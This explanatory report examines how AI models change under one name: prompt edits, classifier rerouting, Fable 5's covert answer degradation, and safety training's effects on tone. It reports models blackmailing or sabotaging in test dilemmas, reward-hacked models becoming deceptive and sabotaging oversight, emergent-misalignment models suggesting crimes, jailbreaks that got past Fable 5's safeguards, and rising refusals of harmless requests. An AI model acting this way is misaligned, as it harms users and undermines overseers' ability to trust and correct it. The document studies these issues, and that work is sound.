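All three models were safer with harmful requests in the app, but they also refused more harmless ones. These refusals rose by about half a percentage point for Fable 5 and Sonnet 4.6 and by less for Opus 4.8, though every model still refused fewer than 1% of harmless requests. Classifiers and switches to another model also affected Fable 5's results, so the system prompt doesn't explain the whole difference. Sonnet 4.6 did worse on child safety conversations in the app, although the margins of error for its two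 scores just meet. Instructions that help one model may not help another, which is a reason to be cautious about giving an older model its successor's prompt.

Anthropic also uses system prompts to correct problems it finds after training. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. Anthropic says it largely fixed this by updating the claude.ai prompt, and that it is working on the problem in training for future releases. For questions about illegal drugs, it also changed the prompt first, to stop the model from giving specific doses and combinations. A prompt can therefore give a current model some of the behaviour that its successor will learn in training.

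These edits don't affect the API, and the archive is incomplete even for the apps. According to Anthropic, the pages for current models contain one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It uses other versions elsewhere and does not publish them. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about its tool for ending conversations, the model described rules that are not in the published prompt and attributed them to other text that the app adds for particular features. An unchanged entry in the archive is therefore weak evidence that the model's instructions in a user's chats stayed the same.

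### Faults in the serving software

Opus 4 also changed for a reason unrelated to safety. Within weeks of Opus 4.1's release, a botched upgrade to the software that runs the models reduced the quality of both, although their weights stayed the same. Users were right to complain that the models had got worse, which Willison (2025) found notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. Some people suspected Anthropic of degrading its models to save money, but the company blamed bugs and denied ever degrading them intentionally.

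### Classifiers that hand a request to another model

Anthropic's Fable 5 provides examples of two other ways behaviour can change under the same model name. Fable 5 was new in June 2026, so neither example involves a company altering an older model.

Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to a small number of vetted partners. For Fable 5's general release, Anthropic added classifiers that flag requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, or attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model. In the Claude app, the latest Opus model answers flagged requests instead, and the app notifies the user. The API blocks flagged requests by default and returns a reason, but programmers can choose to have another model answer automatically.

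The two models share weights, so differences between their scores show the effect of these safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In about a fifth of its attempts, Fable 5 triggered a safeguard and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests the ability to repair real software, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%.

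Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 but suspended it three days later, when the US government imposed export controls on it. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around the model's safeguards to make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models could do the same, but it still trained another classifier to block the technique before Fable 5 returned on July 1.

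Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Anthropic deliberately accepts some of these mistakes. Its classifiers allow only requests that look clearly safe, so an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary is still unlikely to obtain anything dangerous. Anthropic had made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

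A programmer who asked Fable 5 to help debug a network tool on June 10 might have received an answer from Fable. On July 2, the same request might have produced a notice, along with an answer from Opus 4.8. Anthropic attributed the difference to the new classifier and did not mention retraining Fable. Anthropic's rule at launch was to send flagged requests to the most recent Opus model, so a new Opus release could also change the answers to those requests without any change to Fable 5.

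In this case an older model stood in for a newer one, the reverse of what happened to GPT-4o users. A developer can also apply a new model's safeguards to an older one. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.8 in a public contest that rewarded people for breaking the model's cybersecurity protections. It used Fable 5's classifier and a probe, a small detector that reads a model's internal activity. Anthropic had to train the probe specifically for Opus 4.8. In about 100,000 attempts, contestants got past the safeguards on only two tasks, both among the simpler ones. Anthropic used this setup for testing and does not say that it applied the same protections to the Opus 4.8 that customers use. Still, the contest shows that a company can bring an older model close to its successor's standard on one kind of risk without retraining it.

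### Fable 5's hidden interventions

Fable 5's original system card also described safeguards that users could not see. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. When someone asked for help developing frontier language models, such as designing specialised chips or the systems that train a model across many computers, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

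Anthropic named three possible methods. The simplest is prompt modification, in which software changes a request or adds instructions to it before the model receives it. The user sees only the original message and the model's reply to the altered one.

A steering vector is a direction in the model's internal activity, such as the one Lu and colleagues found between assistant-like and other roles. Software adds the vector to that activity while the model calculates its next word, which makes some kinds of output more likely and others less likely. The stored weights stay the same, and the developer can apply the vector to one request and leave it out of the next.

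The third method, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, is harder to classify. The developer trains a small set of additional numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. The serving software can then load these numbers for selected requests, so those replies depend on both the original weights and the additions. A company could truthfully say that a model's weights had not changed while some users received answers shaped by further training.

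Such interventions can affect more than the skill they target. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in Mythos 5. It found no increase in apparent distress with the version it launched.

Anthropic's stated reason was that Fable 5 might help other companies develop powerful AI systems faster, and that those systems could pose similar risks without comparable safeguards. It was uncertain how severe this danger was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that enforcing the rules technically would keep those most willing to break them from gaining an advantage. Hiding a block also makes it harder to evade, because someone who sees one can reword the request and try again.

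Researchers objected within hours of the release, and Goldman (2026) collected their responses in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled that Anthropic would restrict his access to a leading model "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power.

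These critics objected to both the restriction and its secrecy. A commentary on the system card, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends Anthropic's right to stop others from using its models to build frontier systems but calls hiding the restriction a serious mistake. The objection to secrecy is stronger. A researcher can respond to a refusal by using another tool, but may trust a deliberately weakened answer, build on it, or report it as a fair measure of what Fable 5 can do.

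On June 10, the day after the release, Anthropic told Fortune that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and promised to make the safeguards visible, though it kept the restriction itself. It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. By June 11 it had revised the system card and recorded the change in a changelog. From then on, flagged requests about frontier AI development in the Claude app went openly to Opus 4.8. Two days earlier, Fable 5 might have given a weakened answer without telling the user.

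## Why would training for safety change a model's tone and personality?

There are good reasons to expect safety training to affect a model's tone and personality, although OpenAI published no measure of tone for its October 2025 safety update to GPT-5 Instant. Such training rewards whole replies or teaches the model to imitate them, and the safer replies may also differ in warmth, length or confidence. Inside a model, features linked to tone and features linked to harmful behaviour can also change together. The size and direction of the change depend on the training data, though, and in most of the controlled experiments researchers train a model to be warmer and then measure its safety, rather than training it for safety and measuring its tone.

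### How a reward for safety can change tone

If reinforcement learning only maximised the reward, a model could end up producing strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model before this round of training. For a given prompt, training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × divergence from the reference model

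The divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the trained model's replies, where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give reply y. β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference model.

Training can improve this total by shifting a little probability from one reply to another, as long as the gain in reward exceeds the extra penalty. Writing r(y) for the reward, no shift helps once r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the same for every reply. Rearranging gives the optimum:

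π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Each reply's new probability is its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model can answer a distressed user in one of four ways. Safe replies earn a reward of 1, unsafe replies earn 0, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the probability of each safe reply by exp(2), or about 7.39, and the probability of each unsafe reply by 1. Dividing each result by their sum, 4.96, gives the final probabilities.

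| Kind of reply | Before training | Reward | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and safe | 30% | 1 | 44.7% |
| Warm and unsafe | 30% | 0 | 6.0% |
| Formal and safe | 32% | 1 | 47.7% |
| Formal and unsafe | 8% | 0 | 1.6% |

Training raises the share of safe replies from 62% to about 92%, but it also lowers the share of warm replies from 60% to about 51%, although the reward does not depend on tone. This happens because half of the original model's warm replies were unsafe, compared with only a fifth of its formal ones, so most of the unsafe replies that training removed were warm. The safe replies did not become any colder, since the ratio of warm to formal among them is still 30 to 32.

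The same reward would have made the model warmer if its formal replies had been unsafe more often than its warm ones. A smaller β strengthens the effect only until every reply is safe. At that point, 48% of replies are still warm, because 48% of the safe replies were warm at the start.

Variety also falls in this example. Entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, drops from 1.86 to 1.37 bits, which is like going from about 3.6 equally likely kinds of reply to about 2.6. Safety training can instead increase variety, for example if the model starts out nearly always giving the same unsafe reply.

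A developer can correct the loss of warmth, but only after measuring tone and deciding that it is worth rewarding. In this example, a bonus of about 0.19 for warm replies would keep them at 60% and reduce the share of safe replies only from 92.3% to 91.5%.

In practice, a model has an enormous number of possible replies, and training usually stops before it reaches the optimum. The reward may also favour a certain tone directly, because anyone who judges whether a reply to a grieving person is appropriate is partly judging how it sounds. Safety and character can also be linked because the same team works on both. Anthropic's *Alignment* describes a single team that trains Claude to be harmless and tries to build the ideal assistant persona.

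The formula also treats each prompt separately, so it can't explain why training on conversations about self-harm would alter a reply about pasta. But the same weights produce both replies, and research on models' internal activity gives some idea of how a change could spread from one subject to another.

### Measuring traits inside a model

As a language model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations at each successive stage, or layer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which treat a character trait as a direction in the space of possible activations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. From this, software generates two contrasting groups of replies, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't. The persona vector is the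 difference between their average activations:

v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without the trait)

where h stands for the activations at a chosen layer. To measure whether retraining has moved a model along this direction, researchers can give the old and new versions the same prompts and calculate

shift = (mean h after − mean h before) · v / |v|

The dot means multiplying matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results, and |v| is the length of v. A positive shift means that the model's activity has moved towards the trait. Researchers can also use v as a steering vector, adding it to strengthen the trait or subtracting it to weaken it. Anthropic named steering vectors as a possible safeguard for Fable 5.

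Researchers have also extracted vectors for the Big Five, the five dimensions psychologists commonly use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They made one vector for each end of each dimension and found that they could control several traits at once by adding vectors together.

Safety training can also affect tone because directions in a model's activations can overlap. If the directions for caution and formality meet at an angle θ, moving the activations one unit towards caution also moves them cos θ units towards formality. With a cosine of 0.3, that adds an unintended 0.3 units of formality. The overlap could be zero or negative, so researchers have to measure it in each model. They also have to check the replies, because a shift in activations may not noticeably change what the model writes.

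### When narrow training changes the whole character

Evidence that training can affect behaviour beyond its subject comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to behave badly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

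OpenAI researchers found that insecure code was only one of many possible triggers of broad misalignment (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They trained separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, then tested each copy with 44 prompts on other subjects. Only the copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, one copy trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

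Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model. The training only scored its answers and gave it no examples of malicious writing to copy. This suggests that the model already had some representation of a malicious character that the rewards could strengthen. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona" or mentioned personas familiar from jailbreaks.

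To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the harmful training. They then strengthened each one in turn in the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that most reliably produced misalignment. They called the most powerful of these the "toxic persona" feature, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better.

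Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended this work to four open-weight models. Harmful training strengthened features for deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas, as well as for sarcasm, which is a matter of tone. It weakened features tied to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering single features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of replies and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for likely origins of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

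These results show that training on a narrow subject can change a model's general character, and sometimes its tone. They are weaker evidence about ordinary safety tuning, because the researchers trained the models on deliberately bad answers. Wang and colleagues found milder effects under more realistic conditions. Rewarding a model for cheating on real programming tasks made it more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Training on text written by people caused broad misalignment only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or the trained model had become slightly incoherent.

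They also came close to testing the effect of good training. A GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code returned to normal after training on just 200 harmless examples, even when the examples had nothing to do with alignment. So a small amount of good training can also have broad effects, though in this case it restored a character that the model had recently lost. The misalignment test measured malice and encouragement of illegal or unethical acts, so a model that had only become curt or formal would have passed.

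### The assistant axis

Lu and colleagues studied the ordinary assistant character. For each of their 275 roles, they combined five sets of instructions with 240 questions and collected 1,200 replies from each of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They kept the replies in which the model had taken on the role and averaged the activations. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the default assistant and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. It closely matched the main line along which the roles differed, with the default assistant almost at one end.

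The axis combines safety with manner. Traits near the assistant end include "transparent" and "grounded", while "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic" lie towards the other end. The researchers tested the axis with jailbreaks that tell a model to play someone likely to help with a harmful request. Without steering, these succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Steering towards the assistant end made harmful replies significantly less common. Some models refused slightly more often, but usually the model still answered and gave safer advice. When Llama was steered this way and told to play a violent eco-extremist, it answered a question about how to disrupt businesses by suggesting boycotts instead of cyberattacks.

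Steering the models away from the assistant end instead made them take on roles more fully. When told to be an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. With some steering, it described being born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose. Keeping a model closer to the assistant end may therefore make it safer but less convincing in a role.

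Experiments on pretrained models give more direct evidence that the axis affects personality. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the finished versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the pretrained versions as they completed phrases such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". With steering towards the assistant end, the completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Completions from both models also described kinder and friendlier people. Energetic and outgoing traits appeared less often in Gemma's completions, as did creative and curious traits in Llama's.

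This is some of the best evidence that moving a model towards a safer character also changes its personality, though the researchers used steering rather than training. After steering, the models described people who were friendlier and, depending on the model, less lively or less imaginative, which suggests that "colder" is too simple a description of the likely effect.

Much of the variation in personality has little to do with safety. Llama, Qwen and Gemma were all more likely to give harmful replies the further their first reply was from the assistant end, but the correlation was only moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52. Angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant, yet models playing demons gave more harmful replies. A developer could therefore, in principle, suppress demon personas without also suppressing angel ones.

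Lu and colleagues also tried a gentler intervention called activation capping, which acts only when a model moves too far from the assistant end. If h is the activations, v the Assistant Axis and τ the chosen limit, the software replaces h with

h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

When h · v is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. When it is below, the software adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. With the best settings for Qwen and Llama, the cap reduced harmful replies to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. None of these tests covered fiction or role-play. Requests to write in a distinctive voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant end, so a cap could make creative writing blander without affecting the published scores.

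### Persona selection

Marks and colleagues' persona selection model offers an explanation for many of these results. On this account, post-training mainly selects and refines one of the many characters a pretrained model can portray, the assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is:

weight of a character after training ∝ its weight before × how likely it is to give the trained replies

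This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, and it has the same form as the reward formula. But here training selects among characters, who bring their habits to every subject. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's program is more likely than most people to be malicious in general. Training on insecure code therefore gives malicious characters more weight, so the model also shows malice in conversations about money or politics.

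The same reasoning applies to safety training. Suppose a company trains a model to give distressed users a helpline number. A kind counsellor might write such replies, and so might a receptionist reading from a script. If the training examples sound more like the receptionist, the model could become more impersonal even in conversations about holidays, whereas examples that sound like the counsellor could make it warmer.

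Under the two formulas, safety training should affect tone differently. If training selects among replies, a model's tone should change mostly on the kinds of prompts used in training, but if it selects among characters, the tone should change on other prompts too. To tell which is happening, researchers need to compare the model's tone before and after training on some prompts that have nothing to do with safety.

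### What warmth training does to safety

Several experiments have deliberately changed a model's tone and measured the effect on other behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) found that training models on warm replies made them less accurate and more sycophantic. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports an eleven-percentage-point rise in sycophancy, which Ibrahim and colleagues traced to the warmth of the training data.

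Similarly, if warm replies get the reward of 1 in the worked example instead of safe ones, the share of safe replies falls from 62% to about 52%, because warm replies were more often unsafe to begin with. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model more flattering and less safe, may have involved the same kind of correlation.

Cheung and Yang tested this in four small models. In one experiment, they trained each model on 1,431 conversations from different collections and measured how often 300 harmful requests succeeded. Two of the collections, EmpatheticDialogues and ESConv, have empathetic and emotionally supportive conversations. The third has conversations with users who are low in agreeableness, meaning they are sceptical, blunt and hard to pressure.

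| Training data | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40.0% | 59.7% | 36.7% | 94.3% |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 75.0% | 88.3% | 59.0% | 89.7% |
| ESConv | 55.3% | 44.3% | 41.0% | 84.7% |
| Low-agreeableness users | 36.0% | 43.3% | 34.3% | 51.3% |

Training on EmpatheticDialogues made three of the models much easier to misuse. Training on ESConv, which also teaches a model to support people emotionally, did less damage and made Mistral considerably safer. The effect of empathetic training on safety therefore varies with the dataset and the model.

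The collections differ in many ways besides tone, so Cheung and Yang ran a second experiment that started from a single set of conversations. In one version, GPT-4o rewrote only the assistant's replies to make them warmer. After training on this version, two of the four models complied with harmful requests more often. In another version, GPT-4o made the users less agreeable and the assistant both warm and calming. Training on this version made all four models safer and warmer than they had been before.

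Cheung and Yang argue that a model learns to be warm and to go along with the user together, because the assistant does both in most friendly conversations. Conversations with difficult users break that link, because the assistant has to stay warm without giving in. In the worked example's terms, the new data adds replies that are both warm and safe.

Their results favour this account but leave considerable doubt. In the second experiment, only three of the eight comparisons between the paired rewriting and ordinary warmth training were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The scoring also mixes safety with style, since it counts a reply to a harmful request as a successful attack unless it contains one of about 30 stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry". This means a model fails if it refuses in other words and could pass if it apologises before helping.

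The models' activations don't clearly support the explanation either. In Llama, the directions for warmth and for complying with harmful requests overlapped strongly before training, with a cosine of 0.846. The new training reduced the overlap to 0.026, but ordinary warmth training reduced it almost as far, to 0.029. The overlap therefore can't explain why one version of Llama was safer than the other. Cheung and Yang describe this part of their work as exploratory.

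### Does the effect run in reverse?

If warm replies in a particular model are more often unsafe, rewarding safety should make that model less warm, just as rewarding warmth makes it less safe. The warmth experiments make this side effect plausible, but we can't tell from them how large it would be.

Part of the damage in those experiments may not come from warmth. Cheung and Yang cite earlier work in which training on ordinary instructions and answers also made models more willing to produce harmful material. Further training of almost any kind can weaken a model's safeguards, and this general effect is no reason to expect safety training to make a model less warm.

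One version of Cheung and Yang's data comes closer to testing the reverse. They made the users less agreeable and left the assistant's replies unchanged, which recovered much of the safety that ordinary warmth training had lost. Compared with the original models, warmth fell in Qwen and Mistral but rose in Llama and SmolLM3, so a safer model can evidently end up either warmer or colder. The changes were small, and warmth was measured indirectly, by comparing the probability that GPT-2, an older model, gave each reply after a phrase such as "My friend said" with the probability it gave the same reply after one such as "The stranger said".

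Anthropic's own safety training shows more directly how a model can pick up a manner along with safer behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) uses fictional dilemmas in which an AI can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%.

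The researchers then generated new good examples by giving Claude extra instructions to think carefully, admit uncertainty openly, follow established rules and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training, so the model learned to reply this way without being asked. The rate of harmful behaviour fell to about 3%. The new examples contained the same basic decision as the earlier ones but explained the ethical reasons for it more fully.

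Safety training of this kind can directly make a model's style more deliberative, and perhaps more hedged, because that style was part of the training method. Kutasov and colleagues focused on misaligned behaviour and did not report whether the trained models also hedged more when people asked for a recipe or a short story.

### Why some training spreads and some stays narrow

Kutasov and colleagues got similar results from training that looked very different from the test. They wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations (a token is a word or piece of a word) brought the harmful rate down to about 1%, matching the result from about 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote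 each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, the rate was 19%.

Training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, also reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one set of experiments, although the stories were not about blackmail. In separate experiments, the benefit of the constitutional documents survived later reinforcement learning. These results fit persona selection, since the documents described a character instead of demonstrating the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in one of the dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as if some of its safety training were tied to the character called Claude.

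But even this training did not produce a fully unified character. Models answered differently when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what "you" think. The difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with these methods.

More direct training often had narrow effects. Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the test score without improving behaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never chose blackmail, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) described this as a common problem at Anthropic, where alignment training often generalises poorly and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

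Lindsey's experience is an important reason not to generalise too far from emergent misalignment. If developers often fail when they try to change a model's whole character, we shouldn't assume that a safety update will change it by accident. It's also unclear why a few thousand examples of bad advice can corrupt a model broadly, while thousands of examples of good behaviour may barely affect it outside the situations they cover.

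Persona selection suggests one possible answer. We already expect good behaviour from an assistant that has had safety training, so another example of it is little evidence of which character the assistant is. Malicious advice is surprising, which makes it strong evidence of a different character. If this is right, routine safety updates should usually have modest effects on personality. Larger shifts should come from examples that are unusual for the model, such as replies in a markedly different voice, or from training that describes a new character at length.

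Safety training can work in many settings while its effect on tone remains unknown. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not trained for, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they largely preserved general capability. But a model can keep its capabilities while its personality changes, as GPT-4o did when it became sycophantic.

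The changes a user notices in an older model therefore depend largely on what the developer put into the update. New examples of how to answer people in distress may change the model's tone only in those conversations, so a grieving user could notice a difference that a programmer would not. A more detailed description of the model's character is more likely to affect both users.

Developers can look for such differences in real use. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) uses 300,000 conversations to place Claude models on four scales, including one from emotional warmth to rigour. The models differ slightly in their character training and also in many other training decisions, so if one scores as warmer than another, safety training may not be the cause. Anthropic hopes the scales will eventually help it link such differences to particular training choices.

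## Are users right when they say a model's personality has changed?

Users are often right that something has changed, but much less reliable about the cause. Many who complained that ChatGPT had turned cold in August 2025 were talking to a different model. Some users who complained about Claude that month had run into software faults. It is much harder to find a case where users noticed a change of tone and tests then traced it to safety tuning of the same model.

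### The protest over GPT-4o

When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in early August 2025, most users lost access to GPT-4o. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes thousands of people rallying under the hashtag #Keep4o with petitions and personal testimonies. Ingram, in *People fall in love with all kinds of things including AI chatbots*, quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had a warmth that "felt… human". OpenAI soon restored the model for paying users. The protests resumed in January 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o, and users described the newer models as "cold", "robotic" and "soulless".

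These users were right that the personality was different, because they were talking to a different model. But many posts were about something else, so the size of the protest is a poor measure of how many people had noticed a change in personality. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts from the movement. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Many paying customers were angry mainly because OpenAI had taken away their choice of model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers about 57,400 posts and puts 15% of them under experiences with GPT-4o, 11% under the campaign itself and 10% under users' rights and AI governance.

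Some users made the stronger claim that GPT-4o was different when it came back. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, quotes one who felt that ChatGPT "hasn't been the same" since the model returned. In 22% of the community's discussions of models, users reported that a companion's personality had drifted while the model version supposedly stayed the same.

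OpenAI's release notes list no retraining of GPT-4o in that period. The safety router could explain many later complaints but probably few of these, because OpenAI began testing it in the same month the analysis appeared. Returning users might also have continued conversations that contained GPT-5's replies, or have looked for differences after an upsetting week. Settling the question would require GPT-4o's replies to the same messages from before its removal and after its return.

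### Replika and the loss of a companion

In an early case, users of Replika, an AI companion app made by the company Luka, experienced a safety measure as losing a person. About half of the app's users treat their companion as a romantic partner, and until February 2023, paying subscribers could engage in erotic role-play with theirs. Italy's data protection authority then ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content.

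Luka removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning, and companion chatbots that used to join in now bluntly suggested changing the subject. Users wrote that they felt heartbroken and rejected, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March, Luka let people who had joined before February 1 return to the earlier version.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, studied 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the restriction to 141 a day after it, or from about 25% of all posts to 38%. The researchers found no similar rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after an unrelated Replika update in June 2023. These comparisons make it very likely that the restriction caused the reaction, but they don't show that the same people became unhappier.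 Total posts rose from about 93 a day to 374, so much of the anger may have come from people who had rarely posted before.

Free users, who never had access to erotic role-play, also said that their companions' personalities had changed. The restriction may have affected ordinary conversation too, in which case a safety measure changed the persona more broadly. But Luka may have adjusted its filters several times, and other users' angry posts may have influenced what free users reported. The researchers analysed what users wrote about Replika and did not test its replies.

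De Freitas later led a study comparing Replika with ChatGPT, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* and described in Boles's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026). The team collected 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each of two events, Replika's restriction and the launch of GPT-5. A language model classified each post's sentiment and main emotion and flagged mentions of loss, mental health and wanting the old version back. Two of the researchers checked 350 posts by hand, according to Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026). The team also surveyed 1,452 people in seven studies.

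El Cronista's *¿Se puede extrañar a una inteligencia artificial?* gives some effect sizes as Cohen's d, which expresses a change in standard deviations.

| Measure | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the change | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the change | 38% | 33% |
| Increase in sadness (d) | 2.67 | 1.41 |
| Increase in signs of poor mental health (d) | 1.72 | 0.63 |
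| Posts about loss that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

Both groups of users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The share of negative Replika posts stayed high on 29 of the next 30 days. In both studies, 38% of Replika posts were negative after the restriction, but the share beforehand was about 25% in the earlier study and 13% in the later one. The size of the increase depends partly on the method, since the studies used different classifiers and slightly different periods.

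The ChatGPT figures are harder to connect with personality, because a post also counts as negative if it complains that GPT-5 was less creative or that a paying customer could no longer choose a model. The mental health figures come from words such as "depressed" and "can't cope", and De Freitas stresses that they are not clinical assessments.

The surveys suggest that many Replika users feel something other than ordinary customer dissatisfaction. In 2024, De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 of them to imagine losing their companion and various other things. The users expected to be about as disappointed by losing their companion as by losing a favourite app (both scored about 75 out of 100). But they expected to mourn the companion more than an app, a car or a brand, and only a pet ranked higher.

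How strongly someone grieves is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?* summarises MIT Media Lab research on five online communities, which found that users' distress depends less on the technical change than on how they interpret it. A small change to a companion's manner could devastate one person, while someone who uses the same model for spreadsheets might not notice if it were replaced entirely.

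### Did the newer models lose their empathy?

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested the protesters' main complaint by comparing GPT-4o with two later OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations of ten user messages each. Eight were about mental health, including grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts, and six were about companionship, such as a lonely retiree's daily chats and a teenager looking for an AI friend. Each model went through every conversation five times, for a total of 2,100 replies. Another language model scored each reply from 1 to 10, taking the earlier messages into account.

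| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The small differences in empathy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.115), but the differences in the other two scores are much less likely to be (p = 0.001 or lower). The newer models were better at recognising that someone was in danger, but also more willing to give advice that the scoring rules reserve for professionals.

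Averages over whole conversations hid some larger differences. In one conversation with a 17-year-old in acute distress who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis detection score fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, and it failed to recognise the crisis in two of the five runs. GPT-5-mini's average never fell below 7.8. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored higher for advice safety, with 9.68 against GPT-5-mini's 7.64.

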